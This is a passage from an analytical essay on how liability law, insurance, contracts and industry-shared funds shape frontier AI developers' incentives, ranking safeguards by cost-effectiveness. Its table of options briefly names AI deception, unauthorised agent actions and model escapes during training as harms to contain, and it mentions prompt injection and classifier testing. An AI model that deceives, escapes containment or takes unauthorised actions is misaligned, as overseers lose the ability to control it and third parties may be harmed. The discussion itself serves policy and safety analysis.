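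Companies have a legal reason to list every danger in such a filing, so the warning alone is weak evidence, but Trout's figures support it. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in capital to cover unexpected losses of every kind, which is a fifteenth of Friedman's figure for the pandemic.

Developers seem to have far less cover. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays an October 2025 *Financial Times* report, OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks. That would pay for 6% of the $5 billion harm. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money instead, and Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement. The OpenAI figure came from unnamed sources and is now a year old.

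Ordinary business policies may cover some AI accidents without mentioning AI. A general liability policy pays for bodily injury and property damage, a technology errors policy pays for faulty products and services, and a cyber policy pays for some data breaches. If the wording is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder. But Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which make up much of what people fear from a frontier model.

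Insurers are starting to exclude generative AI explicitly from general liability policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that counted 2,369 such exclusions filed in 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers don't necessarily put a filed exclusion in every policy, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited so far. An exclusion's effect also depends on its wording. Excluding claims "for" a chatbot's false statement is fairly narrow, but excluding any loss "arising out of" AI output might apply to an accident in which AI played only a small part.

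Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but these have gaps too. Some cover only a model that the customer has declared, used for a declared purpose. A developer that released one flagship model in September and another in November would have to keep its policy up to date. Such a policy also probably wouldn't cover an agent that broke into a stranger's computer, because that would fall outside its declared purpose. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, an exclusion that could apply to every frontier model if read literally.

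Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's coverage, says that cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury. A developer sued by a family over a death would therefore turn to its general liability policy, but insurers are adding the new AI exclusions to those policies.

### Do insurers make developers safer?

Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counteract it by charging careless customers more or refusing to cover them. In the earlier example of the developer with $2.5 billion under strict liability, suppose the law requires it to insure against the full $5 billion. An insurer that only breaks even would charge $100 million a year without the filter and $50 million with it. Spending $40 million on the filter would save the developer $50 million in premiums,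 so it would buy the filter.

Insurance gives the developer a reason to install the filter only if the law requires the coverage and the insurer can check that the filter is there and working. Without that requirement, the developer would not buy insurance, because it expects to lose only $50 million a year uninsured, while the cheapest insured option costs $90 million. If the insurer can't check for the filter and charges every customer the same, the developer saves nothing by installing the filter.

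Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, collects evidence for and against the idea that insurers reduce harm. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums according to what the inspectors find. Car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one recent study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. But an insurer profits when its customers pay less in damages, whether or not fewer people get hurt. Researchers have found that some cyber insurers bring in lawyers who help keep damaging findings secret, and that insurers covering employment claims mostly teach employers how to avoid being sued.

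The successes tend to involve specialist insurers with a few large customers and a great deal to lose. Frontier AI could fit that description, but insurers have little past data on it. Cyber insurers already make some customers use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require protection against prompt injection, and cites the research behind CaMeL, the system that keeps an agent's instructions apart from untrusted data. An insurer can check fairly easily whether a customer has such protection, but would have far more trouble deciding how much to take off the premium for a year of interpretability research.

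For now, insurers are likely to base prices on rough indicators such as a company's size and the industry it serves. An advantage of this is that a premium that rises with the amount of business makes a developer pay for how much it does as well as how carefully it does it, which negligence law mostly fails to do. But this kind of pricing gives the developer little reason to choose the better of two filters.

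When insurance is expensive, its price can also fail to reflect the value of a precaution. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year. At those rates, OpenAI's $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The filter lowers the true risk by one percentage point, which is much less than the four-point spread in the estimate, so an insurer might not reduce its price at all. Trout expects that insurers would not sell cover much above $500 million.

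He therefore wants a law requiring a handful of frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes, with no exclusions for weapons or infrastructure. Insurance from a subsidiary that insures only its parent would not count. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse, either the developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would make insurance companies pool the risk. Either body would inspect its customers properly, because it would have money at stake and the necessary expertise.

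Two billion dollars would add little to what Anthropic or Google could already pay, so the main benefit would have to come from the inspections. The inspections might work less well under a negligence rule. Trout points out that an insurer covering the whole industry would want every developer to meet the current standard of care, but might not want to pay for research that raised the standard and so made more of its customers liable. Strict liability would remove this reason not to fund the research, because the insurer would have to pay for an accident whether or not the developer had met the standard.

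### What a contract can and cannot shift

A developer can also pass some of the cost to its business customers. Its contract may require a customer to reimburse the developer for claims by third parties (an indemnity), cap what the customer can recover if the model fails, and require the customer to buy insurance.

These contract terms don't bind an injured stranger, who never agreed to them. Suppose a business's AI agent injures her, and a court orders the developer to pay her $10 million. The developer must pay her, then recover the money from the business under the business's indemnity. If the business has only $1 million, the developer loses the other $9 million. Developers therefore have a reason to insist on insurance as well. Even so, International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes Anthropic as telling investors that its "contractual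 protections and insurance may be insufficient".

Contracts can improve safety if they put the cost of a harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. For example, a business that uses an AI agent can limit the agent's access to records, but it can't retrain a frontier model. Suppose a fault in the model causes a $10 million injury, and the injured third party sues only the business. If the contract caps the developer's share at the $50,000 it received in fees, the developer has almost no financial reason to fix the fault.

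### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. Each would contribute according to how risky it is, which a regulator might estimate from how much computing power it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The idea comes from state funds in which insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor.

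Suppose a developer with $1 billion causes the $5 billion harm under strict liability, and four other developers split the remaining $4 billion equally. The filter would reduce each developer's expected payments by $10 million a year. The first developer still wouldn't spend $40 million on it alone, but the five together would save $50 million, so the other four have a reason to contribute or to press the first to install it. They also have a reason to give away their safety research, because a rival's accident would now cost them money.

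AI companies would face the usual problem that each prefers the others to pay. Each would also need to know how its rivals work in order to know what to press for, and these companies guard their secrets closely. Friedman suggests that they could agree on common practices and outside audits, with an exemption from competition law if necessary.

The main objection is moral hazard, since a developer might be more reckless if its rivals had to pay for its mistakes. Friedman's simplest answer is that the rivals would pay only after the developer had run out of money. The developer would still lose as much as it does now, and the rest of the industry would bear the remaining loss instead of the victims. He would allow exceptions where a bankruptcy might itself be dangerous, for example if a hostile buyer could acquire the failed company's models. In those cases he suggests treating the rivals'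 money as a loan.

The American nuclear industry has worked in a similar way since 1975. If an accident's costs exceed the plant's own insurance, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to a legal limit. Trout notes that the operators set up an effective body to police one another only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which suggests that companies have little reason to monitor their competitors when they may never have to pay. He prefers a mutual insurer to which developers pay premiums from the start.

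Shared liability would also be less useful in the largest disasters, because all the developers together could not pay $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe might ruin several of them at once. Its usefulness depends on the underlying law too, as Friedman acknowledges. If victims rarely win against the developer that injured them, its competitors have little to fear. They might even help it fight the claims, because they would not have to pay any damages it avoided.

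## Comparing the options by cost-effectiveness

Developers cannot afford every precaution, so they need a way to rank the options. They can divide either the harm a precaution prevents to anyone, or the reduction in their own expected liability, by the precaution's cost. A government would care about the first ratio, and a company interested only in profit would care about the second.

### Harm avoided and liability avoided

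Suppose a developer is considering three measures that cost $10 million each.

| Measure | Harm prevented | Share the developer would have paid | Liability avoided | Harm avoided per dollar | Liability avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against scams | $60m | 5% | $3m | $6.00 | $0.30 |
| Alerts to parents | $20m | 80% | $16m | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| Stricter contracts with business customers | $0 | n/a | $12m | $0 | $1.20 |

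The scam filter does the most good but is the least cost-effective option for the developer. Few victims will ever learn which model the criminal used, so the filter prevents few claims against the developer. The contracts prevent no injuries, but they save the developer more than they cost because they make customers reimburse it for more claims.

Negligence law can also make a precaution worth more to the developer than to the people it protects. The first $40 million filter in the earlier example prevents $50 million of expected harm, or $1.25 per dollar spent. But it cuts the developer's expected liability by $100 million, or $2.50 per dollar spent, because a careful developer owes nothing for the harm that remains. The second filter prevents another $15 million of expected harm but does not reduce the developer's liability any further.

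A safeguard might add to a developer's liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, points out that the current restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the maker intended. An ordinary safety device can meet its specifications and still fail to prevent an injury. But developers usually give an AI safeguard a goal such as "filter harmful content", so every failure departs from their intention and could trigger strict liability. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". Suppose a developer would not be liable for a $10 million harm. If it added an optional filter that prevented $6 million of that harm, it would pay for the filter and then owe the other $4 million. Geistfeld argues that the tax disappears if courts ask what consumers expect after an adequate warning, since a consumer who knows the risks doesn't expect perfection.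 It is less clear how this would work for third parties who never saw the warning.

Neither measure includes what customers will pay for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a provider that invests in safety and then bargains over fees with several competing firms that use its model. The provider may invest too little because the fees give it only part of the benefit. Making the provider liable for accidents leads to similar results, probably because the provider and the firms can adjust the fee to shift the cost of liability between them. The analysis covers ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

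Tsoy's formula for how accidents fall as spending rises matches one that Gordon and Loeb used for computer security in 2002. With formulas of this type, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on prevention. This limit is a useful check on a budget, but it applies only if the firm can buy safety in small amounts. The $40 million filter is worth buying even though it costs 40% of a $100 million expected loss, because the firm can't buy just part of it.

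### What a test is worth

A test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cost $300 million. A $5 million test would find the flaw 60% of the time, and fixing it would cost $20 million.

| What the developer does | Test | Expected repair | Expected cost of the flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $30m | $30m |
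| Tests, and repairs any flaw it finds | $5m | $1.2m | $12m | $18.2m |
| Tests, and ignores the result | $5m | $0 | $30m | $35m |
| Makes the repair without testing | $0 | $20m | $0 | $20m |

The test is worth $11.8 million more than doing nothing, but only $1.8 million more than making the repair without testing. A developer can repair without testing when the repair is a general safeguard, such as a classifier, but not when engineers need to know what is wrong before they can fix it. The $35 million figure for ignoring the result excludes any punitive damages.

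These figures assume that the test raises no false alarms and that the repair removes all the harm. If the test flagged 20% of sound models, and the developer repaired those too, the expected cost would rise by $3.6 million. If the repair removed only half the harm, it would rise by another $9 million. With both problems, the total would be $30.8 million, and the developer would do better not to test.

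The test's value depends as much on how often managers act on its findings as on its accuracy. With the original figures, the test pays for itself only if they act on at least 30% of the findings. If the developer expects to pay only a third of the $300 million, because some victims can't prove their cases or because it would go bankrupt first, the test costs the developer slightly more than it saves.

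### Waiting, releasing to fewer people or not releasing

A developer can also reduce harm by selling less. The model in the earlier example earns $80 million a year and has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $5 billion harm. Suppose half the revenue comes from customers who account for a fifth of the risk. The table covers the first year and assumes the developer can pay any damages.

| Choice | Profit before damages | Expected harm | Left after damages, negligence | Left after damages, strict liability |
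|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, no filter | $80m | $100m | −$20m | −$20m |
| Full release with the first filter | $40m | $50m | $40m | −$10m |
| Three months' delay, then full release, no filter | $60m | $75m | −$15m | −$15m |
| Release to the safer customers, no filter | $40m | $20m | $40m | $20m |
| No release | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column also gives the net result for society, leaving aside benefits that the developer can't charge for. The narrower release is the best choice by that measure. Under negligence, though, it leaves the developer no better off than a full release with the filter, which causes two and a half times as much expected harm. (The narrower release isn't careless without the filter, because a $40 million filter would then prevent only $10 million of harm.)

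Harm avoided per dollar can mislead a developer choosing between options that exclude one another. The filter, the delay and the decision not to release each prevent $1.25 of harm for every dollar spent or given up, but not releasing improves the net result by $20 million, the filter by $10 million and the delay by $5 million. The developer should compare these net totals. Ratios are useful for choosing small purchases to fill a fixed budget.

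A delay is worth more than this if the developer uses the time to find and fix a fault, and less if customers switch to a rival whose model is just as dangerous.

### A small release as a test

A narrower release can produce information as well as reduce harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that sells a system to a few people, watches its effect on everyone else, and then decides whether to sell it to the whole population. They give Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real example.

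When the risk is high enough to justify a trial, the best number of users in their model is

μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

with a maximum of κ, the number that guarantees an informative result. N is the population, and α lies between 0 and 1, with a lower value meaning that even a small trial tells people a lot. Λ compares benefit with cost. It divides the expected gain from making the later decision with better information by the expected net cost of one more user today.

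Suppose N is 100 million, κ is 1 million and α is 0.5. The trial should then have 250,000 users if Λ is 0.01, and 1 million if Λ is 0.02. The developer's Λ is higher than society's because the developer ignores most of the harm to other people and tends to be more optimistic about the rest. In this example, a developer that overestimates Λ by a factor of two exposes four times as many people.

Liability for actual harm stops a developer from releasing its system too widely if the developer and society agree about the risks. A developer that is more optimistic than society still releases too widely, because it expects to pay little in damages. A tax on expected harm would work if the regulator knew what the developer believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. Guerreiro and his co-authors therefore want a regulator to limit the size of a trial, then use the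 results to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, this works even if the developer couldn't pay for a large harm.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), an earlier version with the same title, reached a different conclusion. It found that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome, even when developers couldn't pay in full, provided testing was cheap. Approval alone failed because developers would still build systems that were too novel and risky. The later model avoids this problem by starting with a system that already exists, and it adds disagreement about risk, which weakens liability. Real developers both choose what to build and disagree about its dangers, so neither version shows whether approval should replace liability or supplement it.

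The later result also depends on the assumption that the regulator is right about the risk. An overly pessimistic regulator would block useful systems. A developer deciding on its own can more safely conclude that its first release should probably be smaller than its product team wants.

### When precautions overlap

Two precautions together usually prevent less harm than the sum of what each would prevent alone. Suppose attackers would cause $100 million of harm, and each of two safeguards misses 10% of attacks. The first leaves $10 million of harm. If the second fails independently, 1% of attacks get past both, so adding it prevents another $9 million. If it misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both, so adding it prevents only $5 million. A second safeguard costing $7 million would be worth buying in the first case but not in the second.

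Two classifiers trained on similar examples may miss the same disguised request. A training-data filter and a classifier probably share fewer weaknesses. To find out how much two safeguards overlap, testers can give the second only the attacks that got past the first. SecureBio did something similar when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers off. The test showed that OpenAI had close to one layer of protection instead of two on the requests it covered, until the company repaired the model's own refusals.

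Other precautions, such as a monitor and the staff who answer its alarms, are worth more together. There is no standard way to combine them. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, makes no claim about the ideal combination of safeguards in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), and notes that their effectiveness may depend on the model and how people access it.

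### Estimating the harm avoided

All these calculations need an estimate of how much harm a safeguard prevents, and a test score doesn't provide one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how to derive this estimate from test results. The developer estimates the harm people would do without the model, then the harm they would do with it, using the results of safeguard tests to judge how many attackers would give up. Suppose criminals would cause $200 million of harm without the model, $260 million with an unprotected model and $215 million with a protected one. The safeguard prevents $45 million of harm, but releasing the protected model still adds $15 million. Developers often lack an estimate of the harm people would do without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that red-team reports rarely measure what people could do with ordinary tools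 such as a search engine.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far. It presents nine models of cybercrime, each combining the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. If 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises to $160 million, and a safeguard that deters half the criminals is worth $80 million a year.

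Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one of the nine risk models, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI available at the time increased the risk. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The numbers still help identify where people disagree, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, adds that a claim stated as a number is easier to prove wrong than one that uses a word such as "significantly".

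Estimates for biological attacks are even less certain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the figure rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies also kept model weights private and prevented jailbreaks, and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards removed almost 90% of the increase, but a developer controls only some of them, and the published summary doesn't say how much each contributed.

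If each life is valued at $10 million, cutting the chance of 100,000 deaths by 0.85 percentage points is worth $8.5 billion a year. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a rise of the same size, from 0.15% to 1.0%, and values it at about $100 billion a year. Most of the difference comes from the death toll, since the higher figure implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, whereas 100,000 was the minimum in the survey. Estimates of a safeguard's value can therefore differ about twelvefold even when people agree on the probabilities.

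Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates after a randomised trial by Active Site measured how much mid-2025 language models helped people with laboratory work, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. A trial of newer models might give a different result.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions this uncertain and to harms nobody can put a price on. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can list all the harmful events that frontier AI might cause. Both objections are fair, but they are stronger reasons to avoid false precision than to avoid comparing costs with benefits. Charles Jones, an economist quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would justify economically large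 precautions. His conclusion doesn't depend on an exact probability, but it considers costs and benefits to society rather than to a developer.

### The options side by side

The entries below describe typical cases.

| Option | Harm it addresses | Main costs | Strength of evidence | How long it lasts | Visibility to a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Misuse of weapons knowledge | Under 1% of training compute; lost useful material | Good, on small models | Life of the model, unless someone retrains it extensively | High: experts can compare filtered and unfiltered models |
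| Unlearning | Misuse of weapons knowledge | Little compute; damage to nearby knowledge | Mixed | Short, if outsiders can retrain the model | Medium: test scores before and after |
| Removable modules | Misuse of specialist knowledge | About 5% to 6% less efficient training | Early, mostly small models | Long in some early tests | Medium: feasibility at full scale is disputed |
| Readable reasoning | Plans that a monitor could catch | Forgone savings in compute | Moderate | Until training or design changes | High: design choices and logs |
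| Safeguard classifiers | Weapons, hacking, self-harm | From under 1% to about 24% more compute; mistaken refusals; staff | Good, but mostly self-reported | Needs regular updates | High: settings, alerts and rivals' practice |
| Limits on agents | Data leaks and unauthorised actions | Unfinished tasks | Good against fixed attacks | As long as the rules fit the agent's tools | High: permissions and logs |
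| Protections for children | Self-harm and dependence | Age checks; interruptions; less use | Limited evidence on injuries | Until users change service | Very high: California lists many of them |
| Alignment research | Deception and unauthorised actions | Staff and compute; rivals share the benefit | Good in tests, uncertain elsewhere | Can help later models | High for published methods, low for research nobody did |
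| Interpretability research | Hidden faults | Staff and compute | Promising on planted faults | Can help later models | Low, unless it produces a warning |
| Red-teaming | Faults the developer can still fix | From thousands of dollars to months of work; delay | Strong for finding faults, weak for ruling them out | Until the model or the attacks change | Very high, including ignored findings |
| Containment and automatic stops | Escapes during training and testing | Engineering; interrupted runs | Mostly from past accidents | As long as someone maintains them | High: alerts and responses |
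| Delay | All outside use, for a time | Perhaps $3m a day | Certain while it lasts, if rivals don't fill the gap | Ends at release | High, but courts seldom require it |
| Narrower release | Use by the riskiest customers | Their revenue; vetting | Depends on identifying them | As long as the limits hold | High: the customer rules are on record |
| No release | All outside use | All the revenue | Certain, if rivals don't fill the gap | Permanent | High, but courts seldom require it |

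The last column explains much of the gap between the two rankings. It is much easier to show a jury a classifier or an approval step than a year of research that might have found a hidden fault, even if the research would have prevented more harm.

### Three developers

The best order also depends on the business. The order below is a judgement based on harm avoided per dollar, for three companies that each do only one thing.

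| Priority | Consumer chatbot firm | Seller of autonomous agents | Publisher of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Protections for children and people in crisis | Containment and limits on permissions | Filtering training data |
| Second | Tests of behaviour before every update | Staged updates | Testing before publication, with safeguards removed |
| Third | Classifiers, with staff to answer alarms | Monitoring with automatic stops | A period of hosted access first |
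| Low | Strict separation of instructions from data | Unlearning weapons knowledge | Classifiers that run beside the model |

The chatbot firm's likely plaintiffs are easy to identify, and the firm has a record of every conversation. For injuries to young users, the two measures mostly agree. Testing for flattery also ranks well because it costs little and need not delay a launch. The measures differ when a user hurts someone else. California's law lets an injured child sue, but not a stranger attacked by a deluded user, so a firm counting only its own liability would favour parental controls over staff who can assess a threat and call the police. A firm that also sells access to a frontier model would need to rank weapons classifiers much higher.

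A company that sells agents faces the risk that every customer's agent will fail at once. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) gives a way to estimate the expected cost. With N customers and average yearly claims of m per customer, ordinary claims cost N × m a year. A fault in the shared model adds an expected q × N × L, where q is the fault's yearly probability and L is the average loss per customer if it occurs. For example, with 10,000 customers and $2,000 of ordinary claims each, ordinary claims come to $20 million a year. If there is a 1% yearly chance of a shared fault that costs each customer $500,000, it adds an expected $50 million a year, but the loss would be $5 billion in the year the fault occurred.

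Having more customers doesn't make a year in which one fault reaches all of them less likely, so the seller should spend heavily on preventing that. If the seller gave each update to 5% of customers first, and the fault always appeared during that stage, the worst case would cost $250 million and the expected saving would be $47.5 million a year. If delaying an update for the other customers by a week cost $20 million, the delay would be worthwhile for two major updates a year but not for three. It wouldn't catch a fault that stayed hidden for months.

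The seller's customers can also prevent some accidents. De Chiara, Manna and Singh find in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that making the businesses that operate AI systems liable can be desirable only if it gets them to monitor those systems. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a rule encourages anyone who could reduce the harm to do too little if it exempts them from liability. The seller should therefore keep some liability as well.

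Limiting what an agent may do alone is a precaution. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) find that making developers pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can stop them from giving products too much autonomy, even if it reduces research. Under present law, courts normally award damages equal to the actual harm, so developers may profit from giving agents more autonomy than is good for third parties. For extreme risks, Chen and Hua conclude that regulation can do better than liability.

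The open-weight publisher can't repair the copies people have downloaded, which makes early testing more valuable. Suppose the $300 million flaw does its damage evenly over five years. A company that hosts its own model and repairs the flaw after three months suffers only $15 million of harm. For that company, the $5 million test would save an expected $0.9 million. For the publisher, it would save $16.8 million. (The host loses this advantage if the harm comes in a single sudden disaster.)

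A developer that publishes a model's weights should test the model without its safeguards, since that is the version an attacker would have. Filtering the training data becomes the top option because it holds up longer than any other measure. If the model is dangerous in ways that filtering doesn't address, the developer may have to keep the weights private.

The gap between the harm an option prevents and the damages it saves could become widest for non-commercial, fully open-source systems. *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (Wu, 2026) argues for exempting these systems from liability, while accepting that openness may increase misuse. Under such an exemption, a data filter would prevent just as much harm but save the publisher nothing in damages.

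Hosting the model for a few months before publishing the weights would give the publisher a chance to find faults while it can still correct them. If the publisher planned to give the weights away, it would lose little revenue by waiting, though outside researchers would get the weights later.
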